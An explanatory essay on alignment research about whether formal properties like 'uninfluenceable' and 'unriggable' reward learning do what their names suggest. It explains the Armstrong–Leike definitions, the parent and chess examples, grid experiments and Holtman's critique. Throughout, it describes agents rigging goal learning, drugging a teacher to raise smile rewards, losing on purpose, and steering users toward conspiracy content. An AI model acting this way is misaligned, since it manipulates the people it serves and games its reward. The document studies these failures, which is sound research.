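# Whether formally defined safety properties do what their names say

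## How a mathematical property gets an everyday name

AI alignment is research that tries to get AI systems to do what people want. In the mathematical part of this work, a researcher writes down a condition that a system either meets or fails (a formal property), gives it an everyday name such as "uninfluenceable", "corrigible" or "manipulable", and proves that some design meets it. The name leads readers to expect something to be true in the world (the intended effect), which the proof may or may not establish.

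In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) call a goal-learning process "uninfluenceable" if the goal depends only on facts outside the learner's control. They wrote that manipulating such a process is "completely impossible". Yet a learner whose goal is to see its teacher smile can provably meet this condition and still gain by drugging the teacher, because the condition only prevents the learner from changing its goal.

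### Agents, environments and arrows

Most of the definitions use terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries to maximise a score. The system is called the agent, and whatever it interacts with is called the environment. On each of a fixed number of turns, the agent performs an action and the environment returns an observation. The history is the whole sequence of actions and observations, written a₁o₁a₂o₂…aₙoₙ.

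The policy (written π) is the rule by which the agent chooses its next action in the light of the history so far. The environment (μ) is also a rule, one that gives the probability of each next observation. The probability of a two-turn history is then a product in which the two rules alternate:

P(h | π, μ) = P(a₁ | π) × P(o₁ | a₁, μ) × P(a₂ | a₁o₁, π) × P(o₂ | a₁o₁a₂, μ)

The first and third factors come from the agent, the second and fourth from the world.

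The agent usually does not know which environment it is in. It starts with a prior (ξ), the probabilities it assigns to the possible environments before it acts. As observations come in, it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, which raises the probability of environments where those observations were more likely.

A reward function assigns a number to each complete history, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected number. Writing a good reward function by hand is hard, because agents tend to find behaviour that scores well but that nobody intended. Much research therefore has the agent learn its reward function, often from people. The learning process is the rule that assigns probabilities to reward functions given a history.

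Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child takes one action (asking the mother or the father) and gets one observation (the answer). There are four possible environments, one for each pair of answers the parents could give. Under the learning process, whichever career the parent names becomes the child's reward function. The child can score more easily as a banker, earning 10 points compared with 1 as a doctor.

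Suppose the prior gives each of the four environments a probability of 1/4, and the mother answers "banker". The probabilities of the two environments in which she would have answered "doctor" drop to zero, and those of the other two rise to 1/2 each. The child now knows the mother's view but has learned nothing about the father's.

Researchers often draw such set-ups as causal graphs, in which each quantity is a node and an arrow from one node to another means that the first affects the second. An agent can affect whatever can be reached by following the arrows forward from its policy. In the child's case, arrows run from the policy to the action, from the action to the history, and from the history to the reward function, so the reward function is downstream of the policy. This is a problem for an agent that learns its goal while pursuing it, because it can do better by steering towards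 a goal that is easy to satisfy. For example, a child who cared only about points would ask whichever parent was going to say "banker".

Armstrong and colleagues would prefer a different graph, in which the arrow into the reward function comes from the environment and no path leads there from the policy. Whoever draws the graph leaves out an arrow on the assumption that there is no effect, but omitting the arrow does not make the assumption true.

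### From the word to the world

Many things have to go right for a property's everyday name to match its effect on people. The word "uninfluenceable" suggests that nothing the learner does can sway what it learns. A formal definition then replaces this everyday meaning, requiring, roughly, that the agent's probabilities for reward functions follow from its beliefs about the environment and a fixed rule linking environments to reward functions.

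The next step is to prove that some design meets the definition. Armstrong and colleagues, for instance, show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable by having the agent adopt the reward function it would have learned if it had followed some fixed default policy.

Somebody then has to build a system to the design. In the paper, the system is a simulated agent on a four-by-three grid, where each parent is a square that supplies an answer when the agent steps on it. The last step is the effect on people, and this experiment has no people in it. That is normal for a first demonstration, but any claim about people has to rest on the earlier steps, which can fail in three places.

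**The definition omits part of the word's meaning.** Armstrong and colleagues also define a weaker property, "unriggable", which a learning process has when its expected result is the same whatever policy the agent follows. They then give an example that meets this definition but looks thoroughly rigged. An agent is about to play chess, and a coin toss decides its side. On heads it plays white and earns a point if white wins; on tails it plays black and earns a point if black wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions without swapping the sides. The process still counts as unriggable because the definition only concerns the average result, and the agent has a probability of 1/2 of ending up with the reward for a white win either way. But after the swap the agent earns its point by losing, and it is much easier to lose a chess game on purpose than to win one.

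**The theorem holds only inside a model.** In the earlier example, a child asks a parent which career to choose and accepts the answer. If the parents always agree under the prior, with "banker" and "doctor" equally likely, this rule is uninfluenceable. If all four pairs of answers are equally likely, the rule is unriggable but not uninfluenceable. If the child is certain that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the rule is riggable, because the child picks a career by picking whom to ask. Only the prior differs between these cases. The theorem is about a rule and a prior together, but "this learner is uninfluenceable" sounds like a statement about the learner alone.

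**The built system, or the people in it, differ from the model.** In the mathematics, a single symbol, M, stands for asking the mother. A working system needs some way to tell that it has asked someone and that this person is a parent. For example, a system that recognised the mother by her voice might accept a recording of her. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that fully defining many uninfluenceable reward functions could require solving the symbol grounding problem, the problem of how symbols get attached to the things they stand for.

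The people can also differ from the model. Suppose that under the child's prior the parents always agree, but in fact they disagree. The proof still holds because it concerns the prior, but the child's career now depends on which parent the child asks. In the grid experiment, the agent with this prior learns to ask the father because he stands closer.

### Wishful names

Worry about flattering names in AI is much older than safety theorems. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) made fun of several bad habits in the field, including the "wishful mnemonic". A mnemonic here is the name a programmer gives to a piece of a program as a reminder of its job. Ireson-Paine, in a commentary also titled *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, explains that the mnemonic is wishful when it describes what the program ought to do and the program does something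 else.

McDermott's best-known example is a researcher who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes his objection that this researcher is "merely begging the question" and may mislead a lot of people, above all the researcher. McDermott recommends calling the loop G0034 and then trying to convince somebody that it carries out some part of understanding.

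In an extract that Alex Turner reproduces in *Dreams of AI alignment* (2024), McDermott praises the way ordinary programming names things for their purpose, since people there already understand the task. The practice causes problems when nobody knows how to do what the name describes. For those cases, he offers a second remedy, which is to use a name that describes the mechanism, such as NODE-NET-INTERSECTION-FINDER. People can then openly ask whether finding intersections in a network amounts to understanding.

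The same test works on stored facts. Programs of the period held statements such as "happiness is a state of mind" as links between labelled symbols. McDermott suggested that if STATE-OF-MIND were renamed G1073, the statement that happiness is a G1073 would look much more doubtful. In *Truly Part of You*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argues that if every name in the statement were replaced, no reader could tell whether it was about happiness or hamburgers. All the meaning was in the English words, and the program had no access to it.

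We can replace the name "uninfluenceable" with an arbitrary label, G0034. A learning process is G0034 if, for every history, the probability it gives to each reward function is a weighted average over the possible environments. Each environment contributes a probability that depends only on that environment, weighted by how likely the environment is given the history. This is a good definition, and people can prove things about it. But it has no term for a teacher or any other person, which is hard to notice when the property is called "uninfluenceable".

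Stuart Armstrong drew the connection to symbolic AI himself when he presented the 2020 work to other alignment researchers. He said symbolic AI failed partly because its builders thought they could define something by naming a token and relating it by intuition to a few other named tokens. He thought "learning" invited the same mistake, because calling a process learning and giving it some properties that learning should have is not enough to make it learning.

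His example was a coin lying on a rock. You may visit it in an hour, and you want to know which side will be up in two hours. You start with a probability of 1/2 for heads, then become certain of whichever side you see last. This looks like learning, since it has a prior, evidence and an update. But during the visit you can also turn the coin over, and the same prior and update describe you whether you look at the coin or set it.

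The properties "unriggable" and "uninfluenceable" were meant to separate those two cases. They help to do so, but each is also a name given to a mathematical property, so it is still open to question whether the property does what the name says. Armstrong also kept using "learning process" for the general case, including processes in which the agent more or less writes its own goal, which he called a judgement call.

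Mitchell grants that AI researchers often use human terms as shorthand, but argues that these terms can mislead the public and unconsciously shape how experts see their own systems. She extends McDermott's complaint to benchmarks, the standard tests on which researchers compare systems. After programs passed the human score on tests with names like "Reading Comprehension Dataset", headlines announced that computers were getting better than humans at reading. The headlines inferred a general ability from the name of a test that measured only a narrow form of it. That inference is still faulty, even though language models have improved enormously since Mitchell wrote.

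Turner makes the same complaint about alignment research, where he distrusts "reward", "optimal", "agent" and "power-seeking", among many other terms. Some of these terms mislead by sounding too alarming rather than too reassuring. He estimates that he lost about 3,000 hours to such "word games". One reader replied that it would be better to police arguments than words. The reader said he uses "expectation" to mean a weighted average, and would rather not have to prove each time that he isn't attributing an inner life to a program. Turner answered that he had concluded people were confused only after talking to them and finding mistakes in their reasoning that matched the words.

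The reader's objection seems right for a conversation between two people who both know the definition, but people who don't know it also encounter the names of safety properties.

### Why safety properties are a harder case

A wishful variable name has a fairly limited effect. Most of its readers are programmers with the code in front of them, and anyone who runs UNDERSTAND on a new story can see that it doesn't understand. McDermott was largely concerned about damage to credibility and funding. He suggested that researchers working on "mechanical translation" might have kept their government funding if they had chosen a humbler name for it, such as "word-by-word text manipulation".

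People may use the name of a safety property to decide what a system can access and how closely to monitor it. They make some of these decisions before the system has had a chance to do harm, so no failure has yet corrected any false impression the name gives, and the first failure may be the accident that the property was supposed to prevent. The name is also backed by a proof. The proof covers only the definition, but its certainty makes the name seem more trustworthy, especially to a manager or official who knows the word but not the mathematics.

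A name can also hide a property's drawbacks. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a process people can still change while the system is running is nearly always riggable, so designers who want an unriggable one have to settle a great deal beforehand. Many people would consider the ability to correct a system's goals after switching it on a safety feature, but under this definition it will almost always make the process "riggable", a word that suggests a defect.

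## Uninfluenceable and unriggable reward learning

Systems that learn a reward function usually work in two stages. They first learn the function, for example from people's demonstrations or judgements, and then train to maximise it. Armstrong and colleagues studied an agent that does both at once, in a single run they call "one life", and can therefore steer its learning towards an easy goal.

In one small example, a program asks a user for a secret password and earns reward when the user types the right one. The program earns the most reward by telling the user the password.

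Armstrong (2015) had already named this kind of manipulation in *Motivated Value Selection*. He claimed that an agent can avoid it completely if it works with probabilities over possible goals and meets certain requirements, though nobody yet knew of a general agent that met them.

The problem is visible in the formula for what the agent maximises. Write ρ for the learning process, h for a complete history and R for a reward function. The value of a policy π under the prior ξ is then

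V(π) = Σₕ P(h | π, ξ) × [ Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) × R(h) ]

The formula scores each possible history of the run by the reward functions the agent would hold at the end of it, then takes the average. R scores the history, and the history also determines, through ρ, which R is used. Since the agent's actions help make the history, they also help determine which reward functions score it.

In the example of the child who asks a parent about a career, the part in square brackets is 10 if the child hears "banker" and 1 if the child hears "doctor", whichever parent answers and whatever the child believes about the parents. This is why Armstrong and colleagues say that nobody can tell from an agent's combined score whether its learning process is riggable. Their definitions do not directly describe how an agent behaves.

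### The two definitions

The definition of "uninfluenceable" uses a second rule, η, which gives probabilities to reward functions in the light of the environment μ. The learning process ρ is uninfluenceable for a prior ξ if there is some η such that, for every reward function and every complete history,

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) × P(μ | h, ξ)

The agent never sees the environment directly, so it relies on the probabilities on the far right, which are its beliefs about which environment it is in. Its actions can affect those beliefs, because some actions reveal more than others. But η takes no history as input, so in this model no action changes which goal belongs to which environment.

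"Unriggable" needs the idea of an average reward function. A reward function is a list of numbers, one for each history, so we can average two of them entry by entry. An even mix of the banker and doctor rewards pays 5.5. Write e(h) for the average of the reward functions that ρ allows after the history h, weighted by their probabilities. The process is unriggable for ξ if, from every partial history h′, the sum

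Σₕ P(h | h′, π, ξ) × e(h)

comes out the same for every policy π.

Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable. If we substitute the formula for "uninfluenceable" into this sum, the result depends on the policy only through the agent's expected future beliefs about the environment. For an agent that updates by Bayes' rule, those always equal its present beliefs, a rule called "conservation of expected evidence". (If you expect that looking in a drawer will make you more confident, on average, that your keys are there, you should be more confident already.) The sum is therefore the same for every policy. *Learning and manipulating learning*, Armstrong's own introduction to the paper, presents unriggability as a version of conservation of expected evidence. Armstrong calls unriggability a syntactic condition, because it concerns only the arithmetic of the updates, and uninfluenceability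 a semantic one, because it requires some fact in the world for the agent to learn.

An agent in an unriggable process can still choose how much it learns. In one of Armstrong's examples, somebody has tossed a coin and the result decides the agent's goal. The agent can look at the coin and become certain, or not look and stay at 50-50. Its average belief is the same either way, but the remaining variance is 0 if it looks and 1/4 if it doesn't. If the agent could set the coin to heads, the average would move and the process would be riggable.

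Another of his examples is more worrying. A household robot is waiting for a person to choose between tidying and cooking, and it thinks the two choices are equally likely. If it tosses a coin now and adopts the result, the expected probability of each choice is still one half, so the learning process counts as unriggable. The robot may even gain by this, because it can start work sooner, but the person's choice no longer makes any difference. The stronger definition, uninfluenceability, rules this out.

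The word "uninfluenceable" has had more than one definition. *Uninfluenceable learning agents*, an earlier post by Armstrong, requires the learning process to depend only on the initial state of the world, but this need only hold in some "counterfactually equivalent" version of that world. The 2020 definition takes the environments and the prior as given, which makes it easier to check.

### Three beliefs about the same parents

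BD is the world in which the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor", and BB, DB and DD are named the same way. We can now use the definitions to check why the same rule has different properties under different priors.

**The parents always agree.** The prior gives 1/2 each to BB and DD. Let η assign the banker reward to BB and the doctor reward to DD. If the child asks the mother and hears "banker", only BB remains possible, so the formula gives the banker reward a probability of 1, as does the child's rule. The other three histories work the same way, so the process is uninfluenceable, and asking either parent only reveals which world the child is in.

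All four worlds are equally likely, so each parent says "banker" with probability 1/2. The average reward function is therefore half banker and half doctor whichever parent the child asks, which makes the process unriggable.

It isn't uninfluenceable, and Armstrong and colleagues prove this by contradiction. Suppose some η did reproduce the child's rule. If the child asks the mother and hears "banker", the worlds BB and BD are equally likely, and the rule makes the banker reward certain:

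½ × P(banker | η, BB) + ½ × P(banker | η, BD) = 1

No probability exceeds 1, so both of these must equal 1. In particular, η assigns the banker reward to BD. Suppose the child asks the father instead and hears "doctor". The worlds DD and BD are equally likely and the doctor reward is certain, so by the same reasoning η assigns the doctor reward to BD. η can't assign both rewards to BD, so no such η exists. When the parents disagree, no fact about the world determines the child's career until the child chooses which parent to ask.

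Suppose the prior puts all its probability on BD, the environment in which the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". Asking the mother gives the banker reward function and asking the father gives the doctor one, so the average reward function depends on the child's policy and the learning process is riggable. The child learns nothing by asking, since it already knows both answers.

In general, the mother says "banker" with probability P(BB) + P(BD), and the father with probability P(BB) + P(DB). The process is therefore unriggable exactly when P(BD) = P(DB), and uninfluenceable exactly when both are zero.

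Riggable processes can look much more respectable than this one. In *learning and manipulating learning*, Armstrong describes an AI that has to find out whether people prefer cake or death. It can consult two guards, one of whom always lies. Suppose it investigates the guards until it is 99% sure which of them is honest, and then treats that guard's answer as the truth. If it is 98% sure that the red guard is honest, expects him to say "cake", and would find death much easier to deliver, it does better by stopping its investigation at 98%, or by using the extra time to gain control of the guard and force him to say "death".

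Armstrong (2020), in *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms*, translated his set-up into a neighbouring one that deals with reward tampering, where an agent interferes with the process that produces its reward. In a comment on that post, the alignment researcher Ryan Carey suggested a way to think about the two properties in terms of treatment effects. He offered it as a guess. Uninfluenceability would mean that the agent's decision has no effect on the reward function in any individual case, and unriggability that it has no effect on average. (He wrote "riggability" for the latter, but evidently meant its opposite.)

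Suppose the "treatment" is asking the father instead of the mother:

| World | Goal after asking the mother | Goal after asking the father | Change in the child's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BB | banker | banker | 0 |
| BD | banker | doctor | −9 |
| DB | doctor | banker | +9 |
| DD | doctor | doctor | 0 |

If all four worlds are equally likely, the average change is zero, but the choice of parent matters in half of them. The choice is like a drug that cures as many patients as it harms. If the parents always agree, the only possible worlds are BB and DD, and the choice has no effect in either. Carey's gloss fits the example well. It also brings in the familiar problem that nobody observes individual effects directly, since a patient either takes the drug or doesn't, and the child asks only one parent.

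### The ghost

Because individual effects are hidden, two very different worlds can look the same to the agent. Armstrong and colleagues' Theorem 4 builds on this. It states that for any unriggable process there is another process, with another set of environments and another prior, that meets three conditions:

- Each action leads to each observation with the same probability as before.
- After every history, the average reward function is the same as before.
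- The new process is uninfluenceable.

Since the average reward functions match, every policy has the same value under both processes, so the agent's best behaviour is also the same. The new set of environments can always be the set of all deterministic ones, in which each action has a single fixed result.

In 2021, Armstrong gave an example of how this could happen. Take the case with four equally likely worlds, and suppose that a ghost has its own opinion about the child's career. Once the child has decided which parent to ask, the ghost possesses that parent and answers for them. There are now two equally likely worlds, one for each opinion the ghost might have. Whichever parent the child asks still answers "banker" half the time. But the child is now learning a single fact, the ghost's opinion, and can't change it by choosing a parent, so the process is uninfluenceable.

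The two stories differ when the child receives new information before asking. Suppose the child finds the mother's diary and learns that she will say "banker". In the story without the ghost, this leaves the worlds BB and BD. Asking the mother now guarantees the goal worth 10, while asking the father gives an average of 5.5, so the child can steer. If the child finds the ghost's diary instead, it learns what both parents will say and still has nothing to steer.

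Armstrong concluded that a process is uninfluenceable if it is unriggable and stays so under new information. A process that is only unriggable depends on P(BD) and P(DB) being exactly equal, and no common cause keeps them equal. I think this is the most practical result about the two definitions, because a working system constantly picks up stray information, and nearly any of it could make the two probabilities unequal.

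The theorem also guarantees less than its wording suggests. Without a ghost, the uninfluenceable equivalent needs some odd goals. One version that Armstrong and colleagues give assigns to BB one and a half times the banker reward minus half the doctor reward, which comes to 14.5 points. BD and DB get an even mix, worth 5.5, and DD gets the BB formula with the two rewards swapped, worth −3.5. These values produce the right averages. After hearing "banker" from the mother, the child is equally likely to be in BB or BD, and the average of 14.5 and 5.5 is 10. But neither parent named a goal that counts success as a doctor against the child. Another version works just as well, with double the banker reward in BB, double the doctor reward in DD and nothing when the parents disagree. The equivalence gives no reason to prefer either version as an account of what the child is "really" learning.

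Sometimes the equivalent uninfluenceable process also needs impossible worlds. Suppose both parents write down their answers in advance, the child picks a parent, and the child then sees both answers. The child now knows which of the four worlds it is in, so mixing goals across worlds no longer helps. The theorem still gives an equivalent uninfluenceable process, but only after adding twelve impossible environments, in which the child's choice changes what the parents have already written. The prior gives each of the sixteen environments the same probability, and the impossible ones cancel out, so the child's observations are as likely as they were before.

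### Steering at a certain loss

Rigging might seem harmless from the agent's own point of view, since it ends up with a goal it can satisfy. Armstrong and colleagues show that it can cost the agent points by the standard of every goal it might adopt. Return to the child who knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and charge one point for asking the mother, whatever the goal turns out to be:

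| | Ask the mother | Ask the father |
|---|---|---|
| Score by the banker reward | 9 | 10 |
| Score by the doctor reward | 0 | 1 |

Asking the father scores higher in both rows. The child still asks the mother, because that leads to the banker reward and a score of 9 (top left), while asking the father leads to the doctor reward and a score of 1 (bottom right).

The paper defines "sacrificing reward with certainty" as following a policy whose every possible result is worse than every possible result of some other policy, according to every reward function the agent might learn. An agent with an unriggable learning process never does this when it follows its best policy. By Theorem 7, a process is riggable if and only if some relabelling of its reward functions would make the agent's best policy sacrifice reward with certainty. A relabelling replaces each reward function with another but preserves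 mixtures, so an even mix of two reward functions becomes an even mix of their replacements.

The proof builds such a relabelling. If a process is riggable, then at some point in a run two actions, a and a′, lead on average to different reward functions, R₁ and R₂. The relabelling makes every reward function give one point less after a than after a′, and 0 after any other action. It sets R₁ to 1 after a and 2 after a′, and R₂ to −1 after a and 0 after a′. Since a leads to R₁ and a′ leads to R₂, the agent expects 1 point from a and 0 from a′. It therefore takes a, although every reward function gives more after a′.

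Not every riggable agent loses points needlessly. Without the one-point penalty, the child steers towards banking and loses nothing. The theorem shows that the structure of the process makes such losses possible, and that they occur when the rewards have certain values.

Armstrong had earlier described a robot that wastes effort in a different way. It can cook or wash, and a lever determines which of these earns reward. Its best plan is to cook some pizzas and then push the lever to "cooking". The trip to the lever produces no pizza, but it makes the pizzas already cooked earn reward. If the goal were fixed as either cooking or washing, the robot would score better by stopping after the cooking than by making the trip.

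### What would have been in the envelope

Armstrong and colleagues use an envelope to explain their repair, in which the agent adopts the goal it would have learned under a default policy. If we tell an agent to maximise the reward that somebody wrote in an envelope an hour ago, and it follows this properly, its learning process is uninfluenceable because the reward is already written. If we tell it to maximise whatever reward the envelope will contain in an hour, the process is highly riggable because the agent can write the reward itself. We can instead tell it to maximise the reward that the envelope would have contained in an hour if we had never switched the agent on, which makes the process uninfluenceable again. The agent can still put a message in the envelope, but the message gives it no evidence about what would otherwise have been there.

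The general construction takes any learning process ρ and any default policy, written π₀. For each environment, imagine the agent following π₀, work out how likely each history would be, and apply ρ to each of those histories:

P(R | η₀, μ) = Σₕ P(h | π₀, μ) × P(R | h, ρ)

The result depends on the environment and on π₀, but not on the agent's actual actions. It therefore serves as the η in the definition, and the new process is uninfluenceable by construction.

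The choice of default then matters a lot. If the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the default "ask the mother" fixes the banker reward, and the default "ask the father" fixes the doctor reward. Both resulting processes are uninfluenceable, but whoever picks the default now chooses the career instead of the child. Armstrong has suggested two natural defaults, a policy of doing nothing and a policy that aims only to learn, though he warned that a pure learner could be dangerous if nothing else constrained it.

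There is also an algebraic repair that aims only at unriggability. After each action, it adds a correction to the learned reward function so that the average always equals what the default action would have given. Suppose one action forces the goal R, while another lets a fair coin choose between R and R′. If the default is the action that forces R, the corrected coin flip gives either 1.5R − 0.5R′ or 0.5R + 0.5R′. These average to R, but the first gives R′ a negative weight, so the agent may end up pursuing the opposite of something people wanted.

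Settling the goal in advance also has a drawback when the people who supply it change their minds. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model a person's reward function as something that changes over time and that the AI system can influence. In their example, Bob would at first rate being shown conspiracy theories at −100, but the content would turn him into a conspiracy theorist who rates it at +100. A system that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them has a target that isn't settled in advance, and over any run of more than two steps it does best by showing him conspiracy theories every time.

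Suppose instead that the system always uses Bob's initial preferences, which it can't change. If Bob starts out disliking conspiracies, the system leaves him alone. But if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, its best policy is to keep him one, which Carroll and colleagues call "reward lock-in". They compared eight ways of deciding which of a person's preferences should count. Each either led to undesirable influence or was so risk-averse that in many settings the only optimal behaviour was to do nothing. Putting the goal beyond the system's control doesn't settle which of Bob's preferences should define it.

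### The grid experiments

On Armstrong and colleagues' four-by-three grid, the father is one square west of the agent's starting point and the mother is two squares east. Money is one square north of the start and worth 10 points under the banker reward function. A stethoscope is one square south and worth 1 point under the doctor reward function. Each move subtracts 0.1 points. A run ends when the agent takes either object, walks into a wall, or has made ten moves. If the agent hasn't asked either parent, it gives each reward function a probability of 1/2.

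The agents learned by Q-learning, which estimates by trial and error how much each action is worth in each state. There were 36 states, one for each combination of the twelve squares and the agent's three possible beliefs (banker, doctor or undecided). Each set-up ran 1,000 times.

A "standard" agent used the child's original rule, and a "counterfactual" agent used the repaired version. The counterfactual agent's default was to go straight to the mother, so its goal was always whatever she would say. The paper stipulates that the mother's answer is correct when it calculates each agent's true score. If the father's answer were correct instead, some of those scores would be different.

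| What the parents would say | What the standard agent does | Its score by its own goal | Its true score | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four pairs equally likely | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
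| The parents agree, either answer equally likely | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

The environment is small enough to work out the best policies by hand, and the researchers programmed the agents' beliefs directly. The runs therefore illustrate the definitions and make the failures easy to see, but they can't show how often a large trained system would behave this way.

Even when the agent knows that the mother will say "banker", it walks over to ask her, because its rule gives it the banker reward only if her answer is in its history. The detour takes five moves instead of one, so the agent loses 0.4 points under either reward function, which is an example of Theorem 7.

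When both parents would say "doctor", the agent avoids them. Until it asks, half of its goal is still the banker reward, so taking the money is worth half of 10, minus 0.1 for the move. Asking would leave it with a goal worth at most 1 point. By its own measure it scores 4.9, against 0.9 for the counterfactual agent, but its true score is below zero. Someone who looked only at the score each agent was maximising would pick the wrong agent.

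The case with four equally likely worlds is unriggable, so the agent cannot push its goal towards banking. It asks the father because going to him and then to the matching object takes three moves, against five for the mother. It scores 9.7 if he says "banker" and 0.7 if he says "doctor", for an average of 5.2. But half the time the mother would have given a different answer, so the agent fetches the wrong object and its true score is −0.3. This lowers its true average to 2.45. The counterfactual agent takes the longer walk to the mother and averages 5.0.

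## Why an uninfluenceable learner can still manipulate its teacher

Koen Holtman, who designs safety mechanisms for hypothetical advanced AI systems, commented on the 2020 paper under Armstrong's post *learning and manipulating learning*. He would like to see more work that defines safety properties mathematically, but he thinks the paper's approach is "most likely a dead end" because uninfluenceability, as defined there, doesn't have the effects he wants from a property with that name.

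His example is a reward function that measures how much the agent's teacher smiles over the whole history. If the learning process gives this function a probability of 1 after every history, nothing the agent does can change its goal. However, the agent still has a strong incentive to inject the teacher with a drug that causes smiling.

### Three smiles or ten

Holtman says this process is unriggable, and this follows from the definition. If S is the smile function, the average reward function is S after every history, so the sum in the definition is S times the total probability of all the histories. That total is 1 for every policy, so the sum is S whatever the policy.

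The process also meets the stronger definition. Let η give S a probability of 1 in every environment. Then, for every history h,

Σ_μ P(S | η, μ) × P(μ | h, ξ) = Σ_μ 1 × P(μ | h, ξ) = 1

which is what the learning process gives. This works for any prior, whereas the child's rule of obeying a parent is uninfluenceable only under some priors. It is also stable under new information, since no diary the agent might find could change its goal.

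Now suppose the teacher smiles 3 times if the agent does honest work and 10 times if the agent uses the drug. There is only one possible reward function, so honest work is worth 3 and the drug is worth 10. An agent that maximises its expected reward uses the drug.

In the causal graph, the final score depends on the reward function and the history. Uninfluenceability rules out any path from the agent's policy to the reward function, but it must allow the path from the policy through the history to the score, because an agent whose actions never affected its score would have no reason to prefer one action over another. The teacher's smiles are part of the history, so the agent can still influence them.

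An agent with an unriggable process never sacrifices reward with certainty when it follows its best policy. That result is much less reassuring in this example. The honest policy sacrifices reward with certainty, because it gets 3 where the drug gets 10, so the result guarantees that the honest policy is not the agent's best one. The counterfactual repair doesn't help either, because the agent would learn the goal S under any default policy.

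The outcome is the same if we give the agent something to learn. Suppose someone writes a sealed note in advance specifying whether the agent should count smiles in the morning or in the afternoon. The agent can read the note but can't alter it, so it has a fact to learn and its learning process is uninfluenceable. If the drug produces 10 smiles in each half of the day and honest work produces 3, the agent does best by drugging the teacher, whichever half the note specifies.

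Rewards of this kind are plausible, since people's reactions are an obvious thing to measure. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) mentions Russell's hypothesis that social media algorithms influence users' emotions to get more "likes". An algorithm could do this without changing its goal.

They also distinguish some ways an agent can get reward that its designers didn't intend. Rewriting the program that counts smiles would be tampering with the reward function. Holding a photograph of a smiling face in front of the camera would be tampering with the function's inputs. Drugging the teacher leaves the program intact and the teacher really smiling, so it seems closer to what they call "gaming" the reward function, which they exclude from reward tampering. In Holtman's example, uninfluenceability rules out changing the reward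 function, but the agent can still get reward by using the photograph or the drug.

### What the authors promised

Armstrong and colleagues can reasonably reply that they never promised to protect the teacher. They claim only that manipulating the learning process is "completely impossible". In a footnote, they limit the paper to faults in how an agent learns its goal, and set aside faults in the goal itself or in what the agent does.

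In his post, Armstrong thinks "how to learn" comes before "what to learn". We should check whether an AI has learned about any actual variable in the world before we ask whether it has learned the right thing.

Armstrong illustrates this with the two guards, one of whom always lies. Suppose the AI picks a guard at random, asks whether people prefer cake or death, and takes the answer as the truth. If the guard says "cake", either he is honest and people prefer cake, or he is lying and people prefer death. The answer rules out two of the four possibilities, so the AI has learned something. Armstrong counts this as a proper learning process, even though the AI has a 50% chance of asking the liar and pursuing the opposite of what people want.

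He accepts this because he doesn't think an AI can read people's preferences directly from facts about the world. Some rule has to connect what the AI observes to what it should pursue, and many rules are possible. The two properties help distinguish rules that track something in the world from rules that let the AI choose its own answer, but they aren't meant to identify the rule that tracks what people care about.

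This defends the theorems well, but Holtman's objection was to the name, and I think he is right that it doesn't fit. Armstrong and colleagues introduce the problem by pointing out that an agent could manipulate its learning process by manipulating a human, and that humans can be tricked and fooled. Someone who has just read that will expect an "uninfluenceable" learning process to protect the human from manipulation. But the property removes only one motive for manipulating the human, which is to change the agent's own goal. If the goal itself depends on how the human reacts, the agent has another motive, which the property doesn't affect.

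Defining words like "asking" and "parent", which the paper acknowledges it hasn't done, wouldn't help either. Even if "smile" were perfectly defined and the camera never made a mistake, the drug would still produce 10 smiles.

Holtman says he may still want an agent to have the property. He guesses that it might be related to an agent having no incentive to hack its own hardware to change its reward function, but he isn't sure that this guess would hold up.

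### Losing at chess on purpose

The smile example goes wrong because someone chose a bad reward function. The paper's chess example goes wrong even though its reward functions are sensible. The agent can swap them before the coin toss that decides which side it plays, then earn its point by losing.

If we ignore draws and assume the agent wins half the games it tries to win and loses 99% of the games it tries to lose, swapping raises its expected score from 0.5 points to 0.99, even though the process still counts as unriggable.

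The stronger property, uninfluenceability, seems to rule this out. Suppose the coin will land heads whatever the agent does. The agent will get the reward for a white win if it does nothing and the reward for a black win if it swaps. For the process to be uninfluenceable, η would have to assign both rewards to the same world with certainty, which is impossible.

But Theorem 4 guarantees that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable equivalent. Armstrong and colleagues don't work out the equivalent for the chess game, so the construction below is not theirs. It needs only two worlds, X and Y, each with probability 1/2. In X, the coin lands heads if the agent does nothing and tails if it swaps. In Y, it is the other way round. The opponent plays the same way in both.

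| World | Agent's action | Coin | Agent plays | Agent earns a point if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | Does nothing | Heads | White | White wins |
| X | Swaps | Tails | Black | White wins |
| Y | Does nothing | Tails | Black | Black wins |
| Y | Swaps | Heads | White | Black wins |

Whatever the agent does, it sees heads half the time, as it would with an ordinary coin. The last column follows the original rules of the game and depends only on the world, so η can assign the reward for a white win to X and the reward for a black win to Y, which makes the process uninfluenceable. This result is stronger than the theorem guarantees, because the theorem allows a new learning process that matches the old one only on average, while here the learning process is exactly the same and only the prior has changed.

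The agent's best policy is also the same. It swaps, loses on purpose, and expects 0.99 points. But in X and Y the goal is settled from the start, and the swap changes which side the agent plays, whereas with an ordinary coin it changes the agent's goal but not its side. If white has to win, for example, the agent arranges to play black and loses on purpose.

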